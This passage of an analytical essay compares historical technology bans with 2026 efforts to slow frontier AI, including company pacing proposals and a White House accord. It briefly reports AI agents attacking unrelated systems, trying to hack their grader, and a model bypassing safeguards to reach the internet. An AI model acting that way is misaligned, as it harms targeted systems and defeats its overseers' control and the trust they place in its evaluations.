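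- Nuclear power in some countries, at $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year.
- Trials that deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers, which it thinks could have saved 100,000 to a million lives from COVID-19.

Another dozen or so candidates have not yet been investigated. Good evidence of people resisting a really tempting technology is therefore much scarcer than Maas's total suggests.

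### Nuclear weapons

The United States built the first nuclear weapons in 1945, and nine states have them today. In 1963 President Kennedy feared there might be 15 to 25 nuclear states by the 1970s. Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, so 71% to 76% of them have not led to a present-day arsenal. In some of these cases the state only discussed the idea, and in others it did not stop freely. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up their programmes, and Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981.

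Sandberg observes that governments could not keep the basic science secret, but they could restrict raw materials, the processes for refining them, and key components, because the engineering is so demanding. He thinks political pressure has done more than law to stop the weapons from spreading.

Nobody prevented the invention of the atomic bomb. The first serious proposal for international control, the American Baruch Plan, came in 1946, after Hiroshima, and the Soviet Union rejected it. Of the states that built their own nuclear weapons, only South Africa has given them up. This is a discouraging precedent for anyone who wants a dangerous technology never to exist. But the number of states with nuclear weapons also matters. If each had an independent 1% chance of starting a nuclear war in a given period, the total risk would be about 9% with nine such states and 22% with 25.

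### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. It has 189 members but no independent inspection body (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*). A biological weapons programme is also much easier to hide than a nuclear one. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama, quoted in Lab Manager, says that dangerous biological research doesn't take large laboratories or much capacity.

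The Soviet Union helped negotiate the treaty and violated it from the beginning. Its secret programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian pharmaceutical organization, and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious, but they learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in it, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

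The Soviet violation was huge, but it didn't set off an open race. The United States had ended its own offensive programme in 1969, partly because nuclear weapons already gave it a deterrent, and did not restart it. A biological arsenal would have added little to American security, so the United States could hold back even if the Soviet Union was cheating. Sandberg thinks the strong taboo against biological weapons still seems to be limiting their spread, at least for now.

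### Blinding lasers

In October 1995 a United Nations conference adopted a protocol against laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, and it came into force in July 1998. Armies had not yet used such weapons in battle, although a Chinese company was already marketing one. The International Committee of the Red Cross said this was the first time since the 1868 ban on exploding bullets that states had prohibited a militarily useful weapon before anyone used it in battle.

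The protocol has held for three decades, and Sandberg finds little interest in breaking it. Most armies would gain very little from doing so, since they have many other ways to disable a soldier. Doctors treating the victims would also soon notice the violation. Armies have continued to develop lasers that dazzle people temporarily, which may partly circumvent the ban.

### Human cloning and germline editing

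Scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997. Most countries condemned human reproductive cloning and many banned it, but they never agreed on a binding worldwide treaty. In 2005 the UN General Assembly voted 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions, for a non-binding declaration against all human cloning (UN News Centre, *General Assembly ban on all human cloning to be reconsidered by UN*, 2008). The declaration covered cloned embryos for medical research as well as cloned children, although many governments wanted to treat the two differently. There is still no confirmed case of a cloned child, which Sandberg attributes to the fact that hardly anybody wants one.

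Germline editing, which makes genetic changes that a person's descendants inherit, drew similar condemnation, but a scientist used it anyway. In 2015 UNESCO's bioethics committee said that doctors should not make such changes (UN News, 2015). Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui edited embryos to try to make children resistant to HIV, and twin girls were born. In 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

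Demand for edited children was low too, but that didn't stop He Jiankui, a scientist who wanted to be first. Gene editing had become cheap, and he could do it with the ordinary equipment of a fertility clinic. Cloning was much harder, since Dolly was the only success from 277 reconstructed eggs. The world found out about the edited twins because a journalist discovered records of the trial and He Jiankui then announced the births himself. Someone who wanted an edited child without publicity might never have been caught.

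### Strong encryption

In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software as a munition, so exporting it required a licence. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years but never charged him. The government also promoted the Clipper Chip, an encryption device for telephones that would let officials with a warrant listen to calls.

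Barnett and colleagues write that the American restrictions on encryption collapsed within five years. That is about right for the Clipper Chip, though the government kept most of the export controls until 2000. Businesses needed encryption to sell things online, so there was much to gain from breaking the restrictions. Violations were also almost impossible to detect because anyone could copy the code for free. Sandberg likewise blames the failure on the portability of code and the growth of online trade.

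### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, but life almost always uses only one. Proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. Mirror life would be an organism in which all these molecules were reversed. It cannot evolve from existing life, because evolution would have to reverse everything at once, but scientists might eventually build it in a laboratory.

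*From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* describes early enthusiasm for using mirror organisms in industrial biology, where natural viruses could not infect them. Some scientists also expected them to have no effect on other life. But the molecular difference that would protect them from viruses also makes them dangerous. Immune systems recognize bacteria partly by the shapes of their molecules and might miss a mirror bacterium, and the viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might also fail to attack it. It could infect people, animals and crops, and spread through the environment like an invasive species. *Microbial Primer* concludes that neither secure laboratories nor medical countermeasures could reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

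Scientists warned about mirror life as early as 1992. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation still awarded nearly $4 million to two projects that aimed to build mirror cells, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025). In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries published a detailed risk assessment and an article in *Science* that urged people not to create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Some of these scientists had worked towards mirror life and then stopped, as The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* notes. A thorough analysis, signed partly by people who were giving up their own research, changed the field quickly after a general warning had failed to discourage funders for decades.

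As of late 2026, nobody has built a mirror organism. No research group is known to be trying, according to *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026), and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) says scientists might be able to build one in 10 to 30 years. Cost is still a barrier. The 2024 assessment estimated that building one within a decade would take an effort like the Human Genome Project, which cost nearly $3.8 billion. But laboratories have already made some of the parts, including enzymes that copy mirror DNA, and the UN's scientific advisers warn that further progress could make the rest cheaper and widen the range of people who might try.

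The first significant government restriction on mirror organisms came on 20 July 2026, when the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibited federal funding for their creation. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The policy does not ban privately funded work, which would require a new law. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that no government had outlawed such research when the policy came out.

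An earlier American funding ban suggests how much this gap could matter. Since 1996, Congress has refused to fund research that destroys human embryos. Sandberg notes that embryonic stem cell research continued in the United States and elsewhere because private donors and several states paid for it. Mirror life has far fewer potential backers, at least while it remains so expensive and offers so little.

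Scientists disagree about how early to stop work toward mirror bacteria. Mirror versions of single molecules could make longer-lasting drugs, and few people consider them dangerous in themselves. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) reports that some scientists would stop short of building a mirror ribosome, a mirror version of the machine cells use to build proteins. Stopping there would leave a wide margin of safety, but it would rule out an efficient way to make the drugs. WHO thinks better chemical methods could make enough of these molecules without mirror bacteria. Some researchers consider any moratorium premature while the technology is so far off and the threat unproven.

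In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) think someone might still try to create mirror life, either because they reject the warnings or because they believe they could control the organism, perhaps as a weapon. There would be few reliable signs of such an attempt. Kalra and colleagues recommend that the United States work closely with China and promise never to create mirror life, even if it suspects others of doing so. The United States would give up very little by making this promise, because a country gains nothing by being the second to release something that could kill its own population.

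### When bans work

The table compares the six cases, with the durations counted to the end of 2026.

| Technology | What people tried to prevent | Gain to a defector | Visibility of cheating | How long restraint has held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Spread to more states, under a treaty in force since 1970 | Very large | High for enrichment plants and tests | 56 years, though four more states built them and one of those disarmed |
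| Biological weapons | Development and stockpiling, since 1975 | Small for a nuclear power, perhaps larger for others | Low | 51 years on paper, but the Soviet Union cheated from the start |
| Blinding lasers | Use and transfer, since 1995 | Small | High once somebody uses one | 31 years |
| Human cloning and germline editing | Birth of a cloned or edited child, since 1997 | Small, apart from fame | Low | 29 years for cloning, as far as anyone knows; He broke the norm on editing in 2018 |
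| Strong encryption | Export, and use without government access, in the 1990s | Large | Very low | Less than ten years |
| Mirror life | Creation of any mirror organism, since 2024 | Small or negative | Low | Two years, but nobody could have built one yet |

The strength of the legal agreement does not explain whether past restraint succeeded. The Biological Weapons Convention is a binding treaty that nearly every state has joined, yet the Soviet Union, one of its sponsors, secretly violated it on a vast scale. The international agreement on human cloning is only a non-binding UN declaration, which 34 countries voted against, but nobody is known to have cloned a person.

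Sandberg concludes from a wider set of cases that a ban can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure or its use is obvious, when few or no people want it, or when a single authority can decide on the ban and enforce it. Bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, when they have strong incentives to do so, or when many parties are involved.

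Low demand seems to be the most powerful condition in the six cases. It was enough to hold back cloning and blinding lasers, although He's experiment shows that some demand can remain. Visible infrastructure helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons despite strong demand. Encryption had none of the three advantages and was the clearest failure. None of the six had a single point of enforcement, but Sandberg gives an example from online gambling. In 2006 the United States barred banks and card companies from processing payments to gambling sites, which kept a large American market from growing even though determined gamblers could get round the ban.

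Sandberg also finds that bans restrict research more than the use of existing technologies. Drug laws drastically reduced scientific research on illegal drugs but have not stopped people from producing and taking them. Criminals are already breaking the law, whereas researchers usually work openly and depend on grants and a good reputation. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to prevent a technology from being invented, provided that the work still needs professional researchers.

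His summary is nevertheless that "None of the bans have been watertight." How much that matters depends on the harm a single violation could do. A few illegal blinding lasers would injure some soldiers, but the ban would still be worth having. Releasing even one mirror bacterium into the environment could be irreversible, so a ban on mirror life has to succeed every time, which none of the older bans has done.

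### Whether a large enough advantage always wins

Barnett and colleagues propose as a general rule that efforts to prevent a technology's development will fail if it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages", although people may be able to delay or regulate it. They don't count the decline of nuclear power in the United States against the rule, because coal, gas and hydroelectric dams do the same job at a similar price. They think a real test requires a technology with no substitute, such as nuclear weapons.

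None of the six cases contradicts this rule, but only nuclear weapons are a proper test of it. Cloning, blinding lasers and mirror life don't give anyone an overwhelming advantage. Encryption was very useful, but it would have been hard to contain even with modest demand, because people can copy it for free. The three cases that AI Impacts investigated also fall outside the rule, even though the gains are so large. Much of the benefit of geoengineering would go to countries other than the one doing it, nuclear power has substitutes, and a faster vaccine trial mostly benefits the public, not the company or ethics board that has to approve it.

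The rule therefore fits the evidence, but it is hard to refute because one can always say, after a country abandons a technology, that the advantage was never overwhelming. Maas warns that people who hear that a state decided against a weapon tend to assume that the weapon could never have worked, and that the state would otherwise have raced for it. A fair test would need estimates of the advantage made before anyone knew the outcome, and hardly any of the historical work includes them.

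Nuclear weapons also fit the rule less neatly than Barnett and colleagues suggest. Efforts to prevent their spread mostly succeeded, even though they offer a uniquely powerful defence and several dozen countries could probably build them. This is probably because other states changed the incentives. An alliance with the United States gave countries such as Japan and West Germany much of the protection their own bomb would have provided, and a state that tried to build one anyway could expect sanctions or even an attack. So the advantage of a technology depends partly on policy. If enough powerful states are willing to reward restraint and punish defection, they can make an otherwise overwhelming advantage much less attractive, at least to countries weaker than themselves.

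That last condition matters because the existing nuclear powers could put pressure on Taiwan or Libya, but nobody could do the same to the United States in 1945 or the Soviet Union in 1949. The other failures that Barnett and colleagues cite, such as Britain's attempt to stop exports of industrial machinery, also concern technologies that already existed. They show that it is hard for an owner to keep a useful invention to itself, but they don't show that nobody could have agreed to prevent the invention.

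The online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies draws the opposite lesson from the nuclear case. Private companies can't enrich uranium without government oversight, however valuable the cheap energy might be. This is a good example of states restraining their own industries despite the potential profit, but those states were often enriching uranium themselves.

### What the record leaves out

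Historians know much more about the technologies people built than about the ones they dropped. *Technologies in Decline*, a scholarly collection, describes an "innovation bias" in the study of technology, which has focused more on how technologies rise than on how they fall. Maas adds that the public remembers failures of arms control, while weapons that were never built leave little or no trace in the historical record. He concludes that restraint is probably more common than it looks and that we should be somewhat less pessimistic about it.

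But successful cheating leaves few records too. If Pasechnik had stayed in the Soviet Union, the Biological Weapons Convention might have looked like a success for several more years. There could likewise be a cloned child whose parents have told nobody. It is hard to say which gap is larger, so the missing records don't obviously favour optimists or pessimists.

The short period covered is a more serious problem for anyone who hopes to stop a technology forever. Suppose a ban has a steady 1% chance of failing each year. It would have a 75% chance of lasting 29 years, as the restraint on human cloning has, but only a 0.7% chance of lasting 500. A ban with an 8% chance of failing each year would still have about a 9% chance of lasting 29 years. The cloning record is therefore consistent with both a ban that will probably last another 50 years and one that will probably fail within a couple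 of decades.

The most famous examples of longer restraint are doubtful. People often cite China's restrictions on overseas trade from 1371 to 1727 and a supposed Ottoman ban on printing from the 1480s to 1727, but Sandberg finds both highly debatable. The Chinese rules changed repeatedly in purpose and severity, and there is little evidence that the Ottomans ever had a comprehensive ban. Japan's restraint on firearms, which Maas puts at about 250 years, was only partial.

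A handful of failed bans over a few centuries is weak evidence that restraint will always fail, just as one generation without human cloning is weak evidence that restraint can be permanent.

### How frontier AI compares

Restraint is harder for the most advanced AI systems because a company or country that defects stands to gain a lot. A better model can earn money within weeks of release, and military uses give governments their own reasons to want one. Maas lists three features that seem to have helped countries hold back on their own in the past: a long development path with an uncertain payoff and no profitable products along the way, a single institution in charge, and public aversion. In 2022 he judged that AI lacked these features or had them only weakly. The lack of the first is probably the most important difference from nuclear weapons and mirror life, because AI companies can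 sell each model to help fund the next, while the atomic bomb project had nothing to sell along the way.

Cheating is relatively visible, but only while a model is being trained. Training a frontier model currently takes a large, conspicuous data centre, which only a few companies in a few countries can afford. Once the model is trained, anyone who obtains its weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) can copy them, much like encryption software. Training should also become harder to detect as algorithms improve.

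Current attempts to slow AI by agreement are too recent to show how long restraint would last. On the other criteria, AI today most resembles nuclear weapons in the 1940s, because the advantage at stake is very large and only a few actors can pursue it. If the comparison holds, governments could probably limit how many actors have the technology for some time, but would struggle to stop the leading powers from building it.

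AI would be more like mirror life in this respect if the leading powers came to believe that an advanced system was likely to escape their control. A country that built one anyway would then gain little or even lose by it, so the others could hold back with less fear of being overtaken. The scientists who abandoned mirror life did so after a detailed assessment persuaded them that nobody could build it safely. AI researchers have reached no similar agreement, and many work for companies whose income depends on building the next system.

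## Attempts to slow AI by agreement

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published the first widely publicized request for AI companies to hold back together. Its open letter asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk. No leading lab paused, and Musk announced his own AI company less than four months later. The institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until most scientists agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. AI companies continued their development work after the statement was published.

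Both appeals came mostly from people outside the leading companies. In 2026, employees and chief executives of those companies also began to ask for slower progress.

### From "untenable" to slower progress

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company did not build powerful AI, others would do so nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. He wanted only limited rules for the time being, but he saw a decent chance that much stronger action would eventually be justified, if there was stronger evidence of imminent and concrete danger.

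By June, Amodei wanted more than limited rules. According to *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026), he proposed treating the most advanced models like aircraft. Any model above a threshold of computing power would have to pass outside tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed. A company could still develop AI as fast as it could pass the tests. In the same month, authors at Anthropic said the world should have the option of pausing AI development.

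More than 1,100 AI workers signed a petition in July, according to a Bloomberg headline in the newsletter The AI Daily Brief, which also lists a report that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a slowdown, but not for an immediate slowdown, according to the passage quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*.

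On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for a slowdown itself. He gave two reasons:

- *Recursive self-improvement.* Since about the summer, he wrote, AI had been advancing drastically faster, mainly because AI systems were getting better at building their successors. If nobody limited this, progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.
- *The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident.* A swarm of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and that had nothing to do with their task. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the swarm tried to hack into the program that graded its performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

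He had already raised recursive self-improvement in January, when he wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and that models might be able to build their successors by themselves within one or two years. By September he thought the acceleration had arrived, and the incident gave him an example of misaligned agents causing trouble outside a test. This is roughly the kind of evidence he had said in January would justify stronger action. His forecast about the internet is still a judgement, and he offers no calculation to support it.

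Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Every leading company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models. Bank regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in the same way.
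2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law would otherwise prevent them from agreeing.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately, whatever its competitors did.

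Amodei never came to support a halt. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build it first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that people could not build it safely. The last two reasons are about whether a halt is desirable, and they would apply even if everyone obeyed one. Only the first is about feasibility, and it is an argument against a halt by the democracies alone. If China joined, the main obstacle would be verification.

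In January the head of a leading AI company said that substantially slowing AI was untenable, and eight months later he said it was necessary and proposed a way to do it. Competition between companies and countries was much the same in both months. So his claim of inevitability was partly a judgement about whether the benefits of slowing down outweighed the drawbacks, and a few people with enough influence could make it true by acting on it.

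### Competitors, courts and governments

Other industry leaders, including Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI, quickly agreed that AI development needed to slow down. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, says the consensus came after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a dire warning about the technology. Altman called the plan for embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would adopt it too. He welcomed a federal framework of safety standards, but did not think companies needed to wait for new laws or an exemption from antitrust rules.

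The exemption matters because competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to restrict what they produce, and a joint slowdown could look like such an agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver that would let companies hold safety talks. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down was itself an illegal agreement. Whatever the courts decide, the lawsuit gives companies a reason to act separately or ask the government to impose limits, rather than make direct commitments to each other that would reduce what each company loses by slowing down.

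President Trump resisted the calls to slow down. His administration has supported the race to build more powerful models because it does not want the United States to lose its lead over China. The companies also have a financial incentive not to slow down. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public in offerings that could break records, though OpenAI said it would not do so in 2026 while its safety work continued.

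On 21 September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for shared international standards, including common measurements and protocols for reporting incidents. It also lists building an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals. OpenAI intends to use that researcher for alignment work and wants people to remain involved, but this is the kind of system that most worries Amodei.

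OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). On 28 September Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. This is good evidence that a company will sometimes give up a release for safety. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and decided how to respond. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

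Trump hosted the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, for a state visit in September. The White House took steps towards a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other, a move Amodei praised in a footnote. A hotline could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not limit what either country builds.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of every kind. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The controls include protections against AI systems gaining unintended access, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back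 data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026). Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

These promises concern how carefully the companies will work, and none commits them to working more slowly. At the same meeting, Trump supported a rapid expansion of data centres. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." No signatory has a legal duty to comply. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of *Newsweek*'s coverage, Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's capacity for self-policing.

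The administration has since added deadlines. Reuters reported that on 3 December the White House said the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so the companies are supposed to choose their auditors before anyone has settled the minimum those auditors should expect. Still, outsiders can more easily tell whether a company has missed a deadline than whether it has broken a promise to be responsible.

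### What the companies offered in November

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei proposed a law to Congress and listed things Anthropic would do without one. The law would require companies to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally. It would also require government-approved outside tests and embedded evaluators, and the government could block a model even if the company meant to use it only in-house. States could go further than the federal rules in most areas, and a company that complied would still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness.

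The most novel part is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei regards self-improvement as a matter of degree. At one end, companies have long used AI to write routine code. At the other, a model would build its successor, which would build the next, with nobody involved or able to understand the process. He proposes a waiting period to draw a line between these extremes. When a company finishes a significantly more capable model, its researchers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later ones, and carry on with the previous model in the meantime. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

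Anthropic promised a 14-day wait as an experiment. It also delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety projects. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

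On the same day Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They consider it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also want companies to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each new threshold of capability. As a measure of progress they mention perplexity, which is normally how uncertain a model is when it predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. An outside tester could measure this fairly easily. But Altman and Brockman describe the limits as "evolving", so someone could raise them. Downes (2026), in a blog commentary with the same title, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is fair unless someone other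 than the companies decides when a limit can rise.

### How much time this buys

In September Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spent that time on alignment. Within days of the November essay, critics published two estimates that his measures would gain much less time than that.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates how the waiting periods would affect the timing of two milestones: AI that fully automates AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate the effect on the arrival of superintelligence.

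| Waiting period | AI research fully automated (Lifland) | Nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days, as Anthropic promised | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 to 90 days, as Amodei proposed for law | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later, for a 60-day wait |

The delay is longer than a single waiting period because every new model has to wait. It is much shorter than all the waits added together because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their rough agreement does not confirm that the model is right. Lifland calls his assumptions generous because he applies the longer wait to every small improvement from January 2027. A company that could decide for itself which models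 "advance the frontier" might apply it less often.

A 60-day wait would therefore gain about a third of the year that Amodei mentioned as the lower end, and Anthropic's 14-day wait about a tenth. In Gould and Bostock's figures, each day of waiting produces about 2.6 days of delay when the wait is 14 days, and 2.1 when it is 60. If the ratio stayed at 2.1, a one-year delay would require a wait of almost six months. The wait would probably have to be longer, since the ratio seems to fall as the wait grows. The proposed law would let an agency impose a wait that long, but the agency would have to be willing to do so.

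Lifland estimates that the pretraining delay, which sounds more impressive than the 14-day wait, postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait to start the training run. Lifland's estimate is consistent with Amodei's statement that six weeks is a substantial sacrifice, because a delay can use up a good part of a company's lead over a competitor without much affecting when the industry as a whole reaches a dangerous level.

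The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the offer is absurdly small. He had earlier compared AI companies to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first essay to a proposal to slow down to 50 km/h. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he revises the proposed speed to 85 km/h. He supposes that Anthropic would train six more generations of models before losing control, so six waits of 14 days would give humanity 84 extra days. Häggström calls this optimistic because it assumes that nothing progresses during the waits. Gould and Bostock's modelling supports him, since their figure is 37 days.

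Häggström wants Anthropic to stop altogether, whatever its competitors do. Supporters call this SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". He argues that anyone on track to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay doing so. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the plan for delaying superintelligence until 2040, wrote against SURA. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, criticized Alexander's arguments.

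If Anthropic stopped, it would probably delay AI development by a few months at most, because its competitors are close behind. Most of the benefit would have to come from raising awareness. A government would find it very hard to dismiss a company as seeking an advantage if that company had given up its whole business because it considered the work too dangerous. But Anthropic would also lose its influence over how other companies build AI, and nobody knows whether governments would respond. If they would not, the case for stopping unilaterally is much weaker, unless Häggström is right that a company should refuse to take part in something this dangerous even when its refusal changes little.

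### The limits of slowing down without China

Lifland accepts much of Amodei's plan but thinks it leaves out the most important part. He believes making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. Amodei says the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so even the year or two he hopes for could use up the whole lead. Slower American progress might also slow Chinese companies, since they learn partly from American models, but it is hard to know by how much.

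Amodei wants to lengthen the American lead with export controls on chips while also seeking agreement with China. These aims partly conflict. The controls may give China a reason to bargain, since the United States could offer to relax them, but they may also convince it that a slowdown is meant to keep it behind. Lifland would pause American AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The United States would resume only if China was determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing. Pausing first would be more convincing than asking China to slow down while American companies continued, but it would use up part of the lead before anyone knew whether China would agree.

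In September Amodei described several possible levels of agreement with rival governments, according to ABC News. He thought the most feasible was a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as helping people make biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side its deterrent, and argued that a country gives up relatively little by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". A speed limit would be harder to verify than a missile cap, because inspectors could count missile silos but would have to look inside a company to see which model its researchers were using.

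### Whose rules they would be

Some critics object to the companies' role more than to the size of the delay. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, complains that a few firms would set the rules for everyone else. Suspicion is reasonable because the leading companies would help design the tests, and Amodei presents coordinated pacing as a way for them to gain time without sacrificing commercial advantage. Large companies can also pay for audits and evaluators more easily.

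The objection is weaker against the waiting period. A waiting period that applied only to models that advance the frontier would slow the leaders and let smaller companies catch up. A company that wanted to protect its position would gain more from an expensive licence that everybody needed. It also matters less who writes the rules if a public agency can change them, as Amodei proposes.

Gomez fears that the leading companies would control the rest of the industry, whereas Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that they would fail to restrain themselves. He supports Amodei's position on state laws and liability, but considers Anthropic's safety standard woefully inadequate, so he sees little benefit in other companies copying it while they all race to superintelligence. Both writers' concerns favour an outside regulator over a private agreement.

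### Which commitments could hold

The commitments of late 2026 give each party little confidence that the others will comply, so by that measure they are a very early stage of coordination.

| Measure | What would happen to a violator | Who could check | China's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day wait and pretraining delay | Damage to its reputation | Evaluators inside the company | None |
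| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic, with OpenAI promising the same | Damage to the company's reputation | The evaluators themselves | None |
| White House Accord | Political pressure | Auditors whom the companies hire | None |
| Hotline for AI incidents | Diplomatic complaints | Each government, through its own intelligence | A full party, but with no limit on development |
| 60- to 90-day wait, if Congress passed it | Whatever penalties the law set | A government agency and embedded evaluators | None |

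No measure adopted so far legally requires a company to slow down. The Accord is the only joint undertaking among the companies, and the terms the White House has publicized do not mention speed. Anthropic's delays do affect speed, but they are unilateral. OpenAI and Google have not promised to match them, and Anthropic could end its experiment without breaking any agreement.

Verification has made more progress than enforcement. Anthropic's chief executive says evaluators have already started working inside the company. Someone with an employee's access could see whether researchers had started using a new model on day 3 or day 15, which no satellite or electricity meter would reveal. Embedded evaluators may therefore be more useful for a slowdown than for a halt, which would also require finding data centres whose owners had never let an evaluator in. But competitors would have to trust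 the evaluators' reports, and a Chinese company is unlikely to trust a team that an American company had invited in.

Nobody has yet made an agreement to slow AI, so the record since 2023 does not show that one would fail. Companies have shown that they will accept delays of several weeks without a guarantee from their competitors. Amodei is unwilling to impose the 60- to 90-day wait on Anthropic alone, which suggests that longer delays will have to come from law. Lotz reports that calls for new restrictions are growing as the balance of power in Washington is about to shift. A law could bind every company operating in the United States, but it would not cover the Chinese companies that are Amodei's first reason for rejecting a halt.

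## How the order and speed of development change the outcome

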